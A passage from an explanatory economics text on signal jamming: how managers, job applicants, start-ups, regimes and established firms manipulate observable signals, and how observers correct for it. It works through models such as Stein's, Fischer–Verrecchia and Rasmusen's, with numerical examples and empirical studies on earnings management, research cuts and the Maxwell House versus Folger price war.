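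That reply explains the 5.50 better than it explains the 3.56. Managers in Erfurt with hidden ability had the same reason to jam as those in Bonn and London, plus the motive of repaying a good wage, yet they made only half as much effort. Koch and colleagues suggest that hidden effort is a poor way to show willingness, and that this may have helped the players in Erfurt settle on one of the low-effort equilibria, but nobody has tested that. The samples are also small. Students in the same group influence one another, so the Erfurt result rests on a comparison of six groups with seven, and it is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

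The two experiments' findings can still both be true. People jam when their ability is hidden and good results are rewarded. In a job where the employer benefits from effort and can see it, the wish to look hard-working may be the stronger motive.

### Managers who borrow from next year's profit

The managers in Stein's model, who raise this year's profit by giving up investments that outsiders can't see, face investors in much the same way as the students faced firms. Raising this year's profit by b pounds takes c(b) pounds off next year's, so it amounts to borrowing from next year. The first pound borrowed costs 1 + r, where r is the return that investors require, because managers start by dropping projects that were barely worth doing. Each further pound means dropping a better project and costs more. The cost of the last pound is c′(b), and in equilibrium

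c′(b) = (1 + r)(1 + πα₀/r)/(1 − π).

Here π is the fraction of their own shares that managers sell each year. The weight α₀ is the fraction of a surprise in this year's profit that investors add to their forecast for every later year. It corresponds to λ and is larger when changes in profit tend to last.

The formula comes from comparing what managers gain and lose by borrowing one more pound. To keep the sums simple, suppose that they own the whole company. They receive the extra pound at once, as a dividend. Investors raise their forecast for each later year by α₀, which adds α₀/r to the value of the company today, and managers pocket the fraction π of that on the shares they sell. Next year the company earns c′(b) less, which is a loss of c′(b)/(1 + r) in today's money. Managers bear only the fraction 1 − π of this loss, since the buyers of their shares bear the rest. They stop borrowing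 when

1 + πα₀/r = (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r),

and rearranging gives the equation above.

In the earlier example, r was 0.10, π was 0.02 and α₀ was 0.5, so the left-hand side is 1 + 0.02 × 0.5/0.10 = 1.10. Multiplying this by 1.10 and dividing by 0.98 gives the £1.23 quoted there. Managers therefore demand a return of about 23 per cent from hidden projects when capital costs the company 10 per cent. If investors ignored this year's profit when forecasting, managers would demand only about 12 per cent, so nearly all of the distortion comes from the effect on forecasts. The distortion grows quickly with π, and managers who sold 5 per cent of their shares each year would demand about 45 per cent.

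Investors in this model, oddly, have to adjust reported profit upward. Suppose managers borrow £10 million from the next year's profit every year, and the cost of each pound rises evenly from £1.10 for the first to £1.23 for the last. Each year's borrowing then reduces the next year's profit by about £11.7 million. In any year after the first, managers gain £10 million from new borrowing and lose £11.7 million to the previous year's borrowing, so they report £1.7 million less profit than if they had never started. Investors know this and add the £1.7 million back.

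The 23 per cent is an illustration, and Stein offers no estimate of his own. The formula also gives only the return on the last project that managers keep. A company's total loss depends on how many of its hidden projects would return between 10 and 23 per cent.

Stein warned that all this would be hard to test. Managers who want to impress investors will spare a new factory, which anyone can find in the accounts, and cut spending that the accounts don't show separately, so a researcher who looks at published investment figures will miss the cuts. McConnell and Muscarella had found in 1985 that share prices usually rise when companies announce more investment, but this can happen even when managers invest too little. If managers accept only projects that return 23 per cent or more, an announcement is better news than it would be from managers who accept anything above 10 per cent, so prices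 should rise most where managers invest too little. Michael Jensen, an economist who thought that markets disciplined managers well, was therefore wrong to take the 1985 finding as a sign that rational managers would not hold back on investment to please the market.

According to the model, start-ups with a product still in development should feel little pressure, because their current profit is almost no guide to their future. With α₀ at 0.1 and the other figures unchanged, managers would demand 14 or 15 per cent. This would explain how young biotechnology firms can lose money for years and still have high share prices, while a mature company with the same research budget might be tempted to trim it.

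Stein also describes a suggestive case. Analog Devices, an American chip maker, set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in small technology firms. Accounting rules kept these firms' running losses out of Analog's reported profit, whereas research in its own laboratories reduced that profit. In 1985 the rules changed and the firms' losses began to count. Analog's investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing. The business reasons for backing small firms had presumably not weakened that much in two years, but a single company might cut its investments for many other reasons, and Stein called for a broader study.

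### Whether investors see through inflated profits

Investors in Stein's model subtract the right amount from reported earnings to correct for manipulation. To test whether real investors do the same, researchers have mainly studied companies that sell new shares, since these companies have an obvious reason to want a high price. Researchers usually measure manipulation using accruals, the accounting entries that make profit differ from cash. For example, a company that records a sale in December and collects the money in March has a higher profit in the first year without having any more cash that year. Most accruals are a normal part of business, so researchers estimate what is normal for a company of that kind and use the remainder, called discretionary accruals, as a rough measure of what managers chose to add.

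Few of these researchers doubt that companies inflate profits around share issues, but they disagree about whether investors are fooled. Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings management and the underperformance of seasoned equity offerings*, found that when listed companies used discretionary accruals to report higher profits before issuing more shares, their long-run returns after the issue were lower than would normally be expected of such shares. Rangan (1998), in *Earnings management and the performance of seasoned equity offerings*, likewise found that manipulation in the year around the issue predicted later changes in profits and later returns. If investors had subtracted the inflation when they bought, the price would already have allowed for it, and the manipulation should not have predicted returns.

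Companies that sell shares to the public for the first time show the same pattern. Teoh, Welch and Wong, in *Earnings Management and the Long‐Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, ranked these companies by how aggressively they used accruals. Over the next three years, shares in the most aggressive quarter of companies returned about 20 per cent less than shares in the most conservative quarter. In a working paper, *Earnings Management and The Post-Issue Underperformance in Seasoned Equity Offerings*, the same economists test the explanation that investors expect recent profit growth to continue and do not fully adjust for accounting choices they could have looked up.

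Shivakumar (2000), in *Do firms mislead investors by overstating earnings before seasoned equity offerings?*, also found inflated profits around share issues but drew the opposite conclusion. In his data, when a company announces an issue, investors work out that it has inflated its profits and undo the effect, as signal jamming predicts.

The two results rest on different evidence. Shivakumar measured price changes over the few days around a share issue announcement, so the return the shares would otherwise have earned hardly matters. But a fall in price does not prove that investors marked the shares down enough. Long-run returns could show whether they did, if researchers knew what return to expect from these companies over several years. Small errors in the expected return add up over that time, and companies that issue shares may differ from others in risk.

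Part of the conflict may also come from differences between companies. Investors who know only that issuers inflate profits by £5 million on average will subtract £5 million from everyone. They will then overvalue an issuer that added £10 million and undervalue one that added nothing, and the first will later do worse than the second, even though investors are right about the average. A gap in later performance between aggressive and conservative issuers therefore doesn't show that investors as a group are fooled. It does suggest that they could have done better, because they can see accruals in the published accounts, whereas employers can't see coaching on a candidate's CV. The most plausible reading is that investors discount inflated profits, but too uniformly and perhaps too little.

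Investors find outright rule-breaking harder to see through. *Equity and Debt Issuance by Firms Violating GAAP* examines companies that later had to correct their accounts for breaking American accounting rules. When these companies first announced the false profits, investors were misled more by those issuing shares than by the others. Only a small percentage of the rule-breakers issued any securities at the time, so this is weak evidence about ordinary issuers, whose accounts stay within the rules.

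Accruals are also only one of two ways to inflate profits. They shift income between years on paper, at little direct cost, whereas the managers in Stein's model give up real projects. Kothari, Mizik and Roychowdhury (2016), in *Managing for the Moment*, examined both methods as sources of overpricing at share issues, and they too found that inflated profits were linked to poor returns afterwards. The balance between the methods has probably changed since the dispute of the 1990s. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act raised US penalties for false accounts in 2002, and Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that managers then moved from accruals towards real cuts.

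### When a cut in research is a message

There is decent evidence that managers make such cuts, much of it reviewed in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2022, revised June 2026). In a 2005 survey, managers said they would reduce spending on things like research, or delay a new project, to reach a profit target. In 2004 American regulators made mutual funds publish their holdings every quarter instead of every six months, which gave fund managers more reason to worry about short-term prices. A later study found that the companies these funds owned became more short-sighted in their investment, which is the effect of a higher π in Stein's formula. However, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022) estimated that the long-run value companies lose in this way is modest.

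Aghamolla and colleagues argue that some of these cuts give investors useful information. In Stein's model, managers know no more than investors about the lasting part of profits. Suppose instead that a company's share price has fallen and its managers know whether the trouble is temporary. They could say it is temporary whether or not that were true. But a healthy company can put off some research with less harm to its future than one that urgently needs a better product. Healthy companies will then cut more, relative to what they would otherwise have spent, and investors can learn something from a good profit figure about which kind of company they own. This mixes signalling and jamming. As in Spence's model, the sender knows the truth and the better type gives up less to send the signal, but investors see only the total profit and not how much research managers cut to raise it.

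To test this, the researchers needed companies whose shares had fallen through no fault of their own. They used an American scandal of 2003, when regulators accused 25 mutual fund families of illegal trading. Savers withdrew their money, the funds had to sell shares to pay them, and the share prices of sound companies fell. The researchers went through 81,574 quarterly reports from 2000 to 2006 and counted the quarters in which a company cut its research spending and either met the analysts' profit forecast or beat it by no more than a cent per share. This happened in 11 per cent of all quarters. After the scandal, it was 25 percentage points more likely at companies in which the accused funds held large stakes.

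Investors seem to have understood the signal. At companies with large stakes of this kind, the share price rose by 0.9 percentage points more over the three days around the announcement if the company had used a research cut to help reach the forecast, even after the researchers allowed for how surprising the profit was. Other companies saw no such gain. Under pure signal jamming, investors should suspect a cut when profit just reaches the forecast and subtract its effect from the profit, so they have no reason to pay extra for the shares.

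Two other findings are weaker evidence than they seem. Shares in the companies that had cut research did better over the next two years than shares in similar companies, but those similar companies had all missed their forecasts, so the comparison mixes the effect of the cut with the effect of a disappointing profit. The researchers also found that companies which beat the forecast by more than three cents did not get there by cutting research, and took this as a sign that strong companies can do without the signal. A simpler explanation is that investors care mainly about whether a company reaches the forecast, so one that is already well past it has no reason to cut research to add another cent.

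Later spending fits the signalling account better. Companies that had cut research to reach the forecast spent less on it than the comparison companies for two quarters, then gradually caught up and overtook them, as one would expect if their trouble had been temporary. Their managers did give up research they would otherwise have paid for, but in return their investors learned something about how long the trouble would last.

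## When does manipulation mislead the observer after all?

The employer in the coaching example knows what applicants stand to gain, reasons correctly about it, and only has to estimate their ability. Without these advantages, coaching can mislead her in two ways. It can bias her estimates, making them too high or too low on average across applicants. Or it can leave the average right but add noise, making her estimates of individual applicants less accurate.

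### When the employer doesn't know the stakes

Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia published the now-standard model of this problem in 2000. In the model, managers inflate reported earnings, and investors know what this costs a manager but not how much the manager cares about the share price. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6* derives the result step by step, and the derivation applies to coaching almost unchanged.

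Suppose that applicants' stakes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, and have nothing to do with ability. Each applicant knows her own stake and the employer knows only the distribution. Everything else is as before: k is 0.5 and the variances of ability and luck are both 100. An applicant with stake v still buys vλ/k points of coaching, so keen applicants buy more than reluctant ones. The employer can subtract only the average amount, 8λ/k. To her, the remaining differences in coaching look just like luck. They have a variance of 16(λ/k)², or 64λ², so the weight on the measurement becomes

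λ = 100/(100 + 100 + 64λ²).

λ appears on both sides because the more weight the employer gives to the score, the more the coaching of keen and reluctant applicants differs, and the less weight the score deserves. Multiplying out gives

64λ³ + 200λ − 100 = 0.

The left-hand side rises steadily, from −100 when λ is 0 to 8 when λ is 0.5, so there is exactly one solution, at about 0.467.

The average applicant now buys about 7.5 points, and the employer subtracts 7.5. An applicant with a stake of 12 buys 11.2 points, 3.7 more than the employer subtracts. She gives this excess a weight of 0.467 in her estimate, so she overrates the applicant by about 1.7 points. She underrates an applicant with a stake of 4 by the same amount. These errors cancel out across applicants, so unknown stakes add noise to the estimates but no overall bias. For any one applicant, though, the error is systematic, and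 more tests of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

The extra noise raises the employer's typical error only slightly here, from 7.1 points to 7.3. It matters more when luck has less effect on test scores. If luck played no part, an employer who knew the stakes could work out every applicant's ability exactly, but one who didn't would still have a typical error of 5.1 points.

It also matters more when coaching is cheap. With known stakes, the cost of coaching affects neither λ nor the typical error. With unknown stakes, it affects both:

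| Cost parameter (k) | λ | Average coaching | Overrating of an applicant with a stake of 12 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 13.2 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 33.4 | 3.5 | 8.9 |

Only the ratio of stakes to costs matters, so doubling everyone's stake has the same effect as halving k. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, prove a general version of this. They distinguish a person's natural action, which is what the person would do with nobody to impress, from gaming ability, which covers how easily the person can do more. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. In the example, differences in stakes account for about 7 per cent of the variance in scores when k is 0.5 and 18 per cent when it is 0.25. An employer looking for keen staff rather than able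 ones would therefore learn more from the scores at the lower k.

Frankel and Kartik also point out that showing the data to more people can make it less informative for those who already use it. Suppose a second employer starts using the same scores, which doubles the value of a good score to every applicant. The first employer's λ then falls from 0.47 to 0.41 and her typical error rises to 7.7, although her test hasn't changed.

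All this assumes that keenness and ability are unrelated. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) allows them to be correlated. In the example, if less able applicants tend to be keener, with a correlation of −0.5, the employer's typical error is 7.9. If the correlation is +0.5, so that abler applicants tend to be keener, her error falls to 6.6, below the 7.1 she would have if nobody had coaching. Coaching then works a little like education in Spence's model, since the people who buy more of it are on average more able.

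An applicant whom the employer overrates can still lose overall. The applicant with a stake of 12 gains 1.7 points, worth about 21 to her, but spends about 31 on coaching. An applicant profits only if her stake is above 16, which is twice the average, or if it is negative, meaning that she wants a low rating and pays to get it. The normal distribution allows for a few negative stakes. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, gives the equivalent condition for managers, who benefit from being able to inflate or deflate earnings when their stake is far enough from what investors expect. Before managers learn their own stakes, they benefit on average if the variance of the stakes is larger than the square of the mean. In the example, the variance is 16 and the square of the mean is 64, so applicants lose 10.5 on average, compared with 20 if the employer knew every stake.

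### When some of the audience is credulous

Suppose that a quarter of employers have never heard of coaching and so subtract nothing for it, and that applicants care about their average rating across all employers. The credulous employers still allow for luck, so one more point on the score raises their estimate by half a point, as it does for other employers. Applicants therefore buy the same 8 points as before. Three quarters of employers get the average right and the rest put it 4 points too high, so the average estimate across all employers is 1 point too high. Better tests won't remove this bias. Applicants still lose from coaching, since the extra point is worth 8 to them and the coaching costs 16.

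If the credulous employers also ignore luck and take every score at face value, one more point of coaching raises the average rating by 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, so applicants buy 10 points. The well-informed employers reason as before but now have to subtract 10 points, and the credulous ones overrate applicants by 10 points.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a sender who knows the truth and can exaggerate to a mixed audience without penalty. One of their examples is a financial analyst who wants investors as a whole to value a share somewhat above its true worth. Suppose the share is worth £100, the analyst would like an average valuation of £105, and a quarter of investors believe whatever they read. In equilibrium she publishes £120. The sophisticated investors know she always adds £20 and value the share at £100, while the credulous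 ones value it at £120. The average is the £105 she wanted.

In general, if the analyst wants to shift the average by b and a fraction α of the audience is credulous, she exaggerates by b/α, so she exaggerates more when fewer people believe her. If only one investor in ten were credulous, she would publish £150, and the credulous investors would overpay by £50 instead of £20. She wouldn't publish a higher figure because it would push the average above the £105 she wants.

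Probably nobody would accept a figure of £150 as readily as one of £105, and if credulity has a limit, the analyst could not always get the result she wants. Many sellers also want the highest price they can get, not one that is £5 too high, so the cost of exaggerating must be what restrains them, as in the coaching example. The more robust finding is that sophisticated investors can learn the exact truth from a message that badly misleads credulous ones.

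If all investors were sophisticated, a bank would gain nothing on average from its analysts' conflicts of interest and would lose credibility, so it would have its own reasons to separate research from selling shares. When some investors are credulous, the bank profits from the conflict and may prefer to keep it. Kartik and colleagues note that a rule forcing the separation would then protect credulous investors without harming those who could already decode the analysts' figures.

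Kartik and colleagues also consider a single, sophisticated receiver and a sender who faces a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The sender exaggerates, but the receiver infers the truth, so a manipulator's private knowledge is not enough by itself to mislead anyone. This result requires a scale with no upper limit, so that a sender with better news can always send a higher message. For a scale with a maximum, such as marks out of 100, they point to an equilibrium that reveals the truth only up to some level. Above that level, the receiver can't distinguish good news from excellent news.

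### When the observer has to say yes or no

A university needs to know only whether to admit an applicant, not her exact ability. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda (2015) show in *Equilibrium Persuasion* that when the decision is yes or no, manipulation can change how many people get in, even though the university reasons perfectly and its beliefs are right on average.

In their worked example, expressed in points, candidates' abilities are spread evenly between −50 and 50, and the university wants to admit everyone above 0. Luck can move a score by up to 25 points either way, with small movements more likely than large ones. Candidates know their own ability and can pay to raise their scores. Raising a score by 25 points costs half of what a place is worth, and the cost grows with the square of the increase. If candidates couldn't raise their scores, the university would set its cut-off at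 0 and admit half of them.

Candidates near the cut-off make the most effort, because a few more points are most likely to change their result, while those far above or below it make none. Many of those near the cut-off lift themselves just past it, which leaves a gap just below. A candidate who scores exactly the cut-off is therefore more likely to be one of the many who normally score a little higher and had bad luck than one of the few who normally score lower and had good luck. The university should therefore be fairly generous to her. It would need a cut-off of 16.7 points to keep admissions at one half, but a candidate with that score would be well worth admitting. The cut-off settles at 8.3, where the university is indifferent between admitting and rejecting a candidate with that score, and 58.3 per cent of candidates get in.

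The university's estimates are still unbiased, averaging out to the true mean of 0. But it rates a majority of candidates slightly above 0 and the others further below, so its decisions shift in the candidates' favour.

The candidates gain nothing overall, because the extra 8.3 per cent chance of a place is worth exactly what they spend on average. They still do better than in the coaching example, where the money is wasted. The university is worse off because it rejects some good candidates and admits more weak ones. It would do better if it could commit in advance to a cut-off of 16.7, but not as well as if nobody manipulated.

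Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda show that, under their assumptions about luck and ability, the shift can't exceed 10 percentage points if costs grow with the square of effort. The shift also depends on what candidates know about their own ability. If they knew nothing about it, they would all make the same effort, the university would raise its cut-off by that amount, and half of them would get in. Abilities must also be spread evenly around the cut-off, because otherwise noise alone can raise or lower admissions.

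Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda suggest that this might help explain a pattern in British universities. Privately educated applicants have been more likely to get into Cambridge (33.6 per cent succeeded, against 25.7 per cent from state schools), but a separate study found privately educated students 5 per cent less likely to get a first-class degree. The model predicts this pattern if private schools make coaching cheaper, even when the university sets the correct cut-off for each group. But the same pattern would appear if admissions tutors subtracted too little for coaching, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

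### When the manipulator knows the truth and reports again and again

In *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2021) model an investor who watches a start-up's performance reports and must decide when to pull out. The start-up knows whether it is sound or hopeless. Its reports improve at a steady average rate if it is sound, but not if it is hopeless, unless it pays to fake some or all of the improvement. The reports are noisy, and the investor can pull out only at board meetings, which come at irregular intervals.

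A hopeless start-up that cares enough about the future can't settle on honest reports, because if the investor expected honesty, good reports would quickly restore her confidence and the start-up would gain by faking them. It can't settle on faking everything either, because the investor would then learn nothing from the reports and faking would waste money. So it fakes part of the improvement, and how much depends on what the investor currently believes.

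In one numerical example, a hopeless start-up reports honestly as long as the investor thinks the chance that it is hopeless is below about 20 per cent, because it is in no danger. As her estimate rises above that, the start-up fakes more and more. Faking peaks at 56.5 per cent, the point at which she becomes willing to pull out. It then drops quickly, and at about 63 per cent the start-up stops faking and waits for the next board meeting. An investor who expected no further news would pull out at 50 per cent, but this investor waits a little longer because the reports may still change her mind.

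Performance can therefore improve just before the investor pulls out. Suppose a sound start-up gains 100 customers a month. If the investor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the start-up is hopeless, and that a hopeless one would fake 20 per cent of this growth, she expects 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 new customers. If the chance rises to 55 per cent and she thinks a hopeless start-up would now fake 60 per cent, she expects 45 + 0.55 × 60 = 78. She expects better figures even though her opinion of the company has fallen. (The faking percentages are made up for illustration.) Ekmekci and colleagues prove that expected performance peaks in this way when the investor pulls out, if board meetings are frequent enough and the start-up is patient enough to fake at all.

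They see the same pattern in some well-known collapses. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain, reported that it had sold 470 per cent more items in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier. The following April its share price fell by 75 per cent after it admitted to inventing sales. Theranos, an American blood-testing company, claimed annual revenues of $100 million in 2014, when the true figure was about $100,000. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Anyone who looks for frauds that ended in a crash will find impressive figures beforehand. Many investors in these companies were also deceived, whereas the investor in the model knows the figures may be false.

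The observer's beliefs are right on average at every moment, so manipulation harms her by making the reports less informative. If she expects a hopeless start-up to fake 90 per cent of the improvement a good one would show, the two types' reports differ by only a tenth as much as honest reports would. She then learns as slowly as she would from honest reports with ten times as much noise.

This is why more precise reports can leave the investor worse off. A better test helped the employer in the coaching example, where everyone bought the same amount of coaching. Here only the hopeless start-up fakes, so faking hides the difference that the investor is trying to detect. When reports are very precise, a hopeless start-up must either fake almost everything or be found out almost at once. Suppose it earns 2 a year if it reports honestly and 1 a year if it fakes everything, and discounts the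 future at a rate of 0.5 a year. Faking for ever is worth 1/0.5 = 2. If board meetings come twice a year on average, a start-up that lets itself be found out can expect only 2/(0.5 + 2) = 0.8, so it fakes. If they come once in ten years, it can expect 2/(0.5 + 0.1) = 3.3, so it reports honestly.

With frequent meetings, an investor with almost perfectly precise reports does no better than one with no reports. Her opinion still changes, but never enough to change her decision. She does best with an intermediate amount of noise in the reports. Less frequent meetings can also help her, because the start-up then fears exposure less. Ekmekci and colleagues find that if both sides become extremely patient, she again learns nothing useful, however noisy the reports are.

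### When the observer doesn't know what the source wants

Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, describe a case where no amount of evidence reveals the truth. People usually assume that enough evidence will, an assumption the paper traces partly to the models of Holmström, Stein, and Fudenberg and Tirole. In the case they describe, a source sends an endless series of messages, each "0" or "1", about a question whose answer is either 0 or 1. Before each message, the source sees a private clue that is right 75 per cent of the time. The messages cost nothing, so this is cheap talk and not signal jamming, but the difficulty is similar to that of unknown stakes.

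Suppose the source is either honest and passes on each clue, or malevolent and reverses it. Of the thousands of messages it sends, 75 per cent are "1". Either the answer is 1 and the source is honest, or the answer is 0 and the source is malevolent. More messages can't reveal which, since both cases would produce the same mixture.

Two listeners with no initial view on the question can therefore reach opposite conclusions, even though both reason correctly from the same messages. A listener who thought the source was 80 per cent likely to be honest will end up 80 per cent sure that the answer is 1, and will stay that sure for ever. One who thought it only 20 per cent likely will end up 80 per cent sure that the answer is 0.

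A second kind of bad source wants listeners to believe 1 whatever the truth is. It ignores its clues and randomly sends "1" 75 per cent of the time, the same rate as an honest source when the answer is 1. A listener who thinks the source is 80 per cent likely to be honest, and who starts with no view on the question, becomes 83 per cent sure of 1 after seeing that 75 per cent of the messages are "1". If 75 per cent are "0" instead, she knows the answer is 0, because only an honest source would have sent them.

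Listeners with accurate starting beliefs are still right on average in both cases, but they can't learn the rest of the truth. Honest sources suffer too, because listeners can't fully believe them. If listeners start with mistaken beliefs about the source, the messages can leave them with lasting errors. Cheng and Hsiaw find that this kind of deception persists even when listeners can pay to check the facts, because too few of them choose to. A source that cares about its reputation has less reason to deceive, though it may then say nothing informative.

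### When the observers have to act together

A government can discourage a revolt by looking strong. Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, analyse a regime that knows its own strength and a large crowd of citizens who don't. Each citizen receives a noisy private report of the regime's strength, and the regime can secretly raise all these reports together, at a cost. Citizens then decide separately whether to attack, and the regime falls if the share who attack is too large for its strength. Attacking is costly, and those who attack benefit only if the regime falls.

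Without manipulation, each citizen attacks if their report is below a certain level, and every regime weaker than a certain strength falls. With manipulation, there is also a single cutoff for reports and a single cutoff for strength. Only regimes of middling strength manipulate, because the weakest can't persuade enough citizens to justify the cost and the strongest have little to fear. If every unit of manipulation costs the same, all the regimes that manipulate raise the reports about them to the same level, so citizens can no longer tell them apart.

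Whether this saves any regime depends on how costly it is to attack:

- If attacking is cheap, citizens attack unless they are fairly sure that the regime will survive. A regime that only just survives is then too far from changing their minds for manipulation to be worth its price. Stronger regimes do manipulate, because they would like to face a smaller attack, but they would have survived anyway. The same regimes fall as before, and the money changes nothing about who stays in power.
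- At intermediate costs, regimes on the edge of falling are inside the band. Some that would have fallen now survive, although citizens know that regimes manipulate and allow for it.
- If attacking is very expensive, few citizens attack in any case, and no regime bothers to manipulate.

These results assume that even the first small amount of manipulation is costly. If that first amount costs almost nothing, as the first point of coaching does, manipulation always saves some regimes.

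Manipulation can succeed even when citizens' private reports are very accurate. Kyriazis and Lou find that when each unit of manipulation costs the same, manipulation becomes fully effective as the noise in the reports shrinks towards zero, so the only regimes that fall are those too weak to survive even if nobody attacked. A very small amount of manipulation is then enough to move almost every citizen's report out of the range in which they would attack, and a citizen who expects the others to stay at home has no reason to attack alone.

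## What happens when rivals manipulate each other's estimates of strength?

Unlike citizens judging a regime, competing firms and hostile states often try to influence each other's judgments while making their own. Economists first studied a one-sided case, in which an established firm manipulates the evidence a newcomer uses to judge its own prospects.

### Driving out a newcomer

For a long time many economists doubted that a firm would ever sell at a loss just to get rid of a competitor. In *Predatory Pricing*, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan trace this doubt to a 1958 article by John McGee. McGee reasoned that a large firm loses more from a low price than its small victim does, because it sells more. A victim that understands this can borrow money and wait for the price to recover.

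In Fudenberg and Tirole's theory, the newcomer leaves because it concludes that its own business is poor, not because it runs out of money or is scared off by a threat. In Rasmusen's account of the model, the newcomer doesn't know its own fixed costs. It also can't observe how hard the established firm is competing, so it may blame its costs for a poor first year. Rasmusen admits that it is odd for a firm not to know its fixed costs, but the argument also works if the newcomer is unsure how profitable the market is.

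The sums are those of the coaching example with one sign reversed. Let θ be what the newcomer would earn in a normal year, in thousands of pounds, and let e be the amount that the established firm secretly takes off its first-year profit:

y = θ − e + noise.

The newcomer adds back the effort it expects, ê, and then updates its estimate as the employer did. Suppose it initially expects to earn 5 a year, both standard deviations are 10 as before, and it will leave after the first year if its estimate falls below 0. Without manipulation, it would leave about 24 per cent of the time. The established firm pays e²/4 to reduce the newcomer's profit by e, and gains 180 if the newcomer leaves.

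Taking off one more unit lowers the newcomer's estimate by half a unit. This makes the newcomer about 2.2 percentage points more likely to leave, which is worth about 4 to the established firm. After e units, the next one costs e/2, so the firm stops at about 8 units, having spent 16.

The newcomer expects this and adds 8 back, so it reaches the same estimate it would have reached without the manipulation and leaves in the same 24 per cent of cases. But the established firm would lose by stopping. If it competed normally while the newcomer still added 8, the newcomer would overestimate its business and leave only 10 per cent of the time, so the established firm would save 16 but lose about 25.

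So the established firm is 16 worse off than if it could bind itself to compete normally. Unlike the employer in the coaching example, the newcomer loses too, because the 8 it adds back on paper is money it really lost. On average, it loses 3 in its first year instead of earning 5, while customers get a year of low prices. A newcomer who foresees this, and for whom entry was only just worthwhile, will stay out. Predation can therefore still protect the established firm by making entry expensive, even though it misleads no one.

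### When the established firm knows the market

In Rasmusen's variant, only the established firm knows the market's size. The rival watches that firm's revenue for a year before deciding whether to enter.

Suppose running a firm costs 10 a year. When two firms share the market, each takes in 12 if the market is large and 8 if it is small, so only a large market can support both. A firm on its own takes in 24 in a large market and 16 in a small one. If an established firm in a large market behaves naturally, it makes a profit of 14 in the first year. A rival then enters, and the firm's profit falls to 2 in the second year, for a total of 16. The firm can instead hold its first-year revenue down to 16, as if the market were small. Its profit that year is then only 6, but if the rival stays out, it makes 14 in the second year, for a total of 20.

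The trick works only if small markets are common enough. If 60 per cent of markets are small and every firm in a large market hides the market's size, the rival sees revenue of 16 everywhere and learns nothing. It would lose 0.4 on average by entering, so it stays out. It knows that 40 per cent of the markets it passes up are large, but can't tell which. Adding back a fixed amount, as the newcomer did, wouldn't help, because both kinds of market now produce the same figure.

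If only 40 per cent of markets are small, the rival would enter despite seeing a revenue of 16, so hiding can't always work. In the equilibrium that Rasmusen calls mixed signal jamming, firms in large markets hide two thirds of the time. A rival who sees 16 then thinks the market is equally likely to be large or small, expects to break even, and enters one time in three. A firm in a large market makes 16 on average whether it hides or not, so it gains nothing from being able to hide. A firm in a small market would make 12 over the two years if the rival could see the truth, but makes 9.3 on average because the rival sometimes enters by mistake. Averaged over both kinds of market, the established firm would be about 1.1 better off if it could not hide.

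This affects who opens up new markets. Rasmusen shows that being able to hide a market's size encourages the first firm to enter when hiding always works, and discourages it when rivals are suspicious.

A firm in a small market can sometimes prove that it isn't hiding a large one. If some level of revenue is so low that a firm in a large market could never produce it, and having the market to itself is valuable enough, the small-market firm will cut its revenue to that level. Rasmusen describes this as signaling that it is not signal jamming. The proof costs the firm money it could have kept if rivals had trusted it.

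Lieberman found in 1987 that established chemical companies expanded after a competitor entered a concentrated market. Rasmusen suggests that they might have been concealing the size of the market, and could stop holding back once the competitor had discovered it. But companies might also expand to defend their market share, so the expansion is weak evidence of concealment.

### The fight over coffee in the eastern United States

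Bolton and colleagues illustrate signal jamming with a real price war. In the early 1970s General Foods' Maxwell House brand dominated coffee sales in the eastern United States, with 43 per cent of the region's market and up to 60 per cent in some cities. Procter & Gamble owned Folger, the most popular coffee in the West, but had never sold coffee in the East. In 1971 it began testing Folger in a few eastern cities.

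General Foods cut the price of Maxwell House in those cities but not elsewhere. In several places it charged less than its average variable cost, the cost per unit excluding overheads, for a year or more. At times the coffee sold for less than the unroasted beans had cost. In Syracuse, General Foods also launched a brand called Horizon. According to the judge who first heard the case, its only purpose was to hinder Folger's entry by imitating Folger's packaging.

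Procter & Gamble could see these prices, so this was not signal jamming in the sense of hidden effort. Bolton and colleagues distinguish secret discounts, which make a newcomer underestimate demand, from open price cuts, which keep it from learning what demand would normally be. They reserve the name "signal jamming" for open cuts, which are closer to what a radio jammer does. Procter & Gamble couldn't correct for the price cuts it saw because it didn't know how many Maxwell House buyers would have switched to Folger at normal prices, which is what its tests were meant to find out.

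Bolton and colleagues give figures for a newcomer in this position. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that demand for its product is high. Before the cost of its factory, it will earn $50,000 if demand is high and $10,000 if not. The factory costs $30,000, so building it without more information would lose $8,000 on average. A market test costs $5,000. If the test shows whether demand is high, the newcomer builds only when it is, and makes $20,000 on the factory. That is worth $6,000 on average, $1,000 more than the test costs. The test isn't worth running if the newcomer thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the established firm will ruin it.

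Procter & Gamble did not try to enter other eastern markets for several years, and took eight years to complete its planned expansion. Internal documents show that General Foods had set out to delay Folger. After the price war in Cleveland and Pittsburgh, General Foods raised its prices again with only a modest loss of market share.

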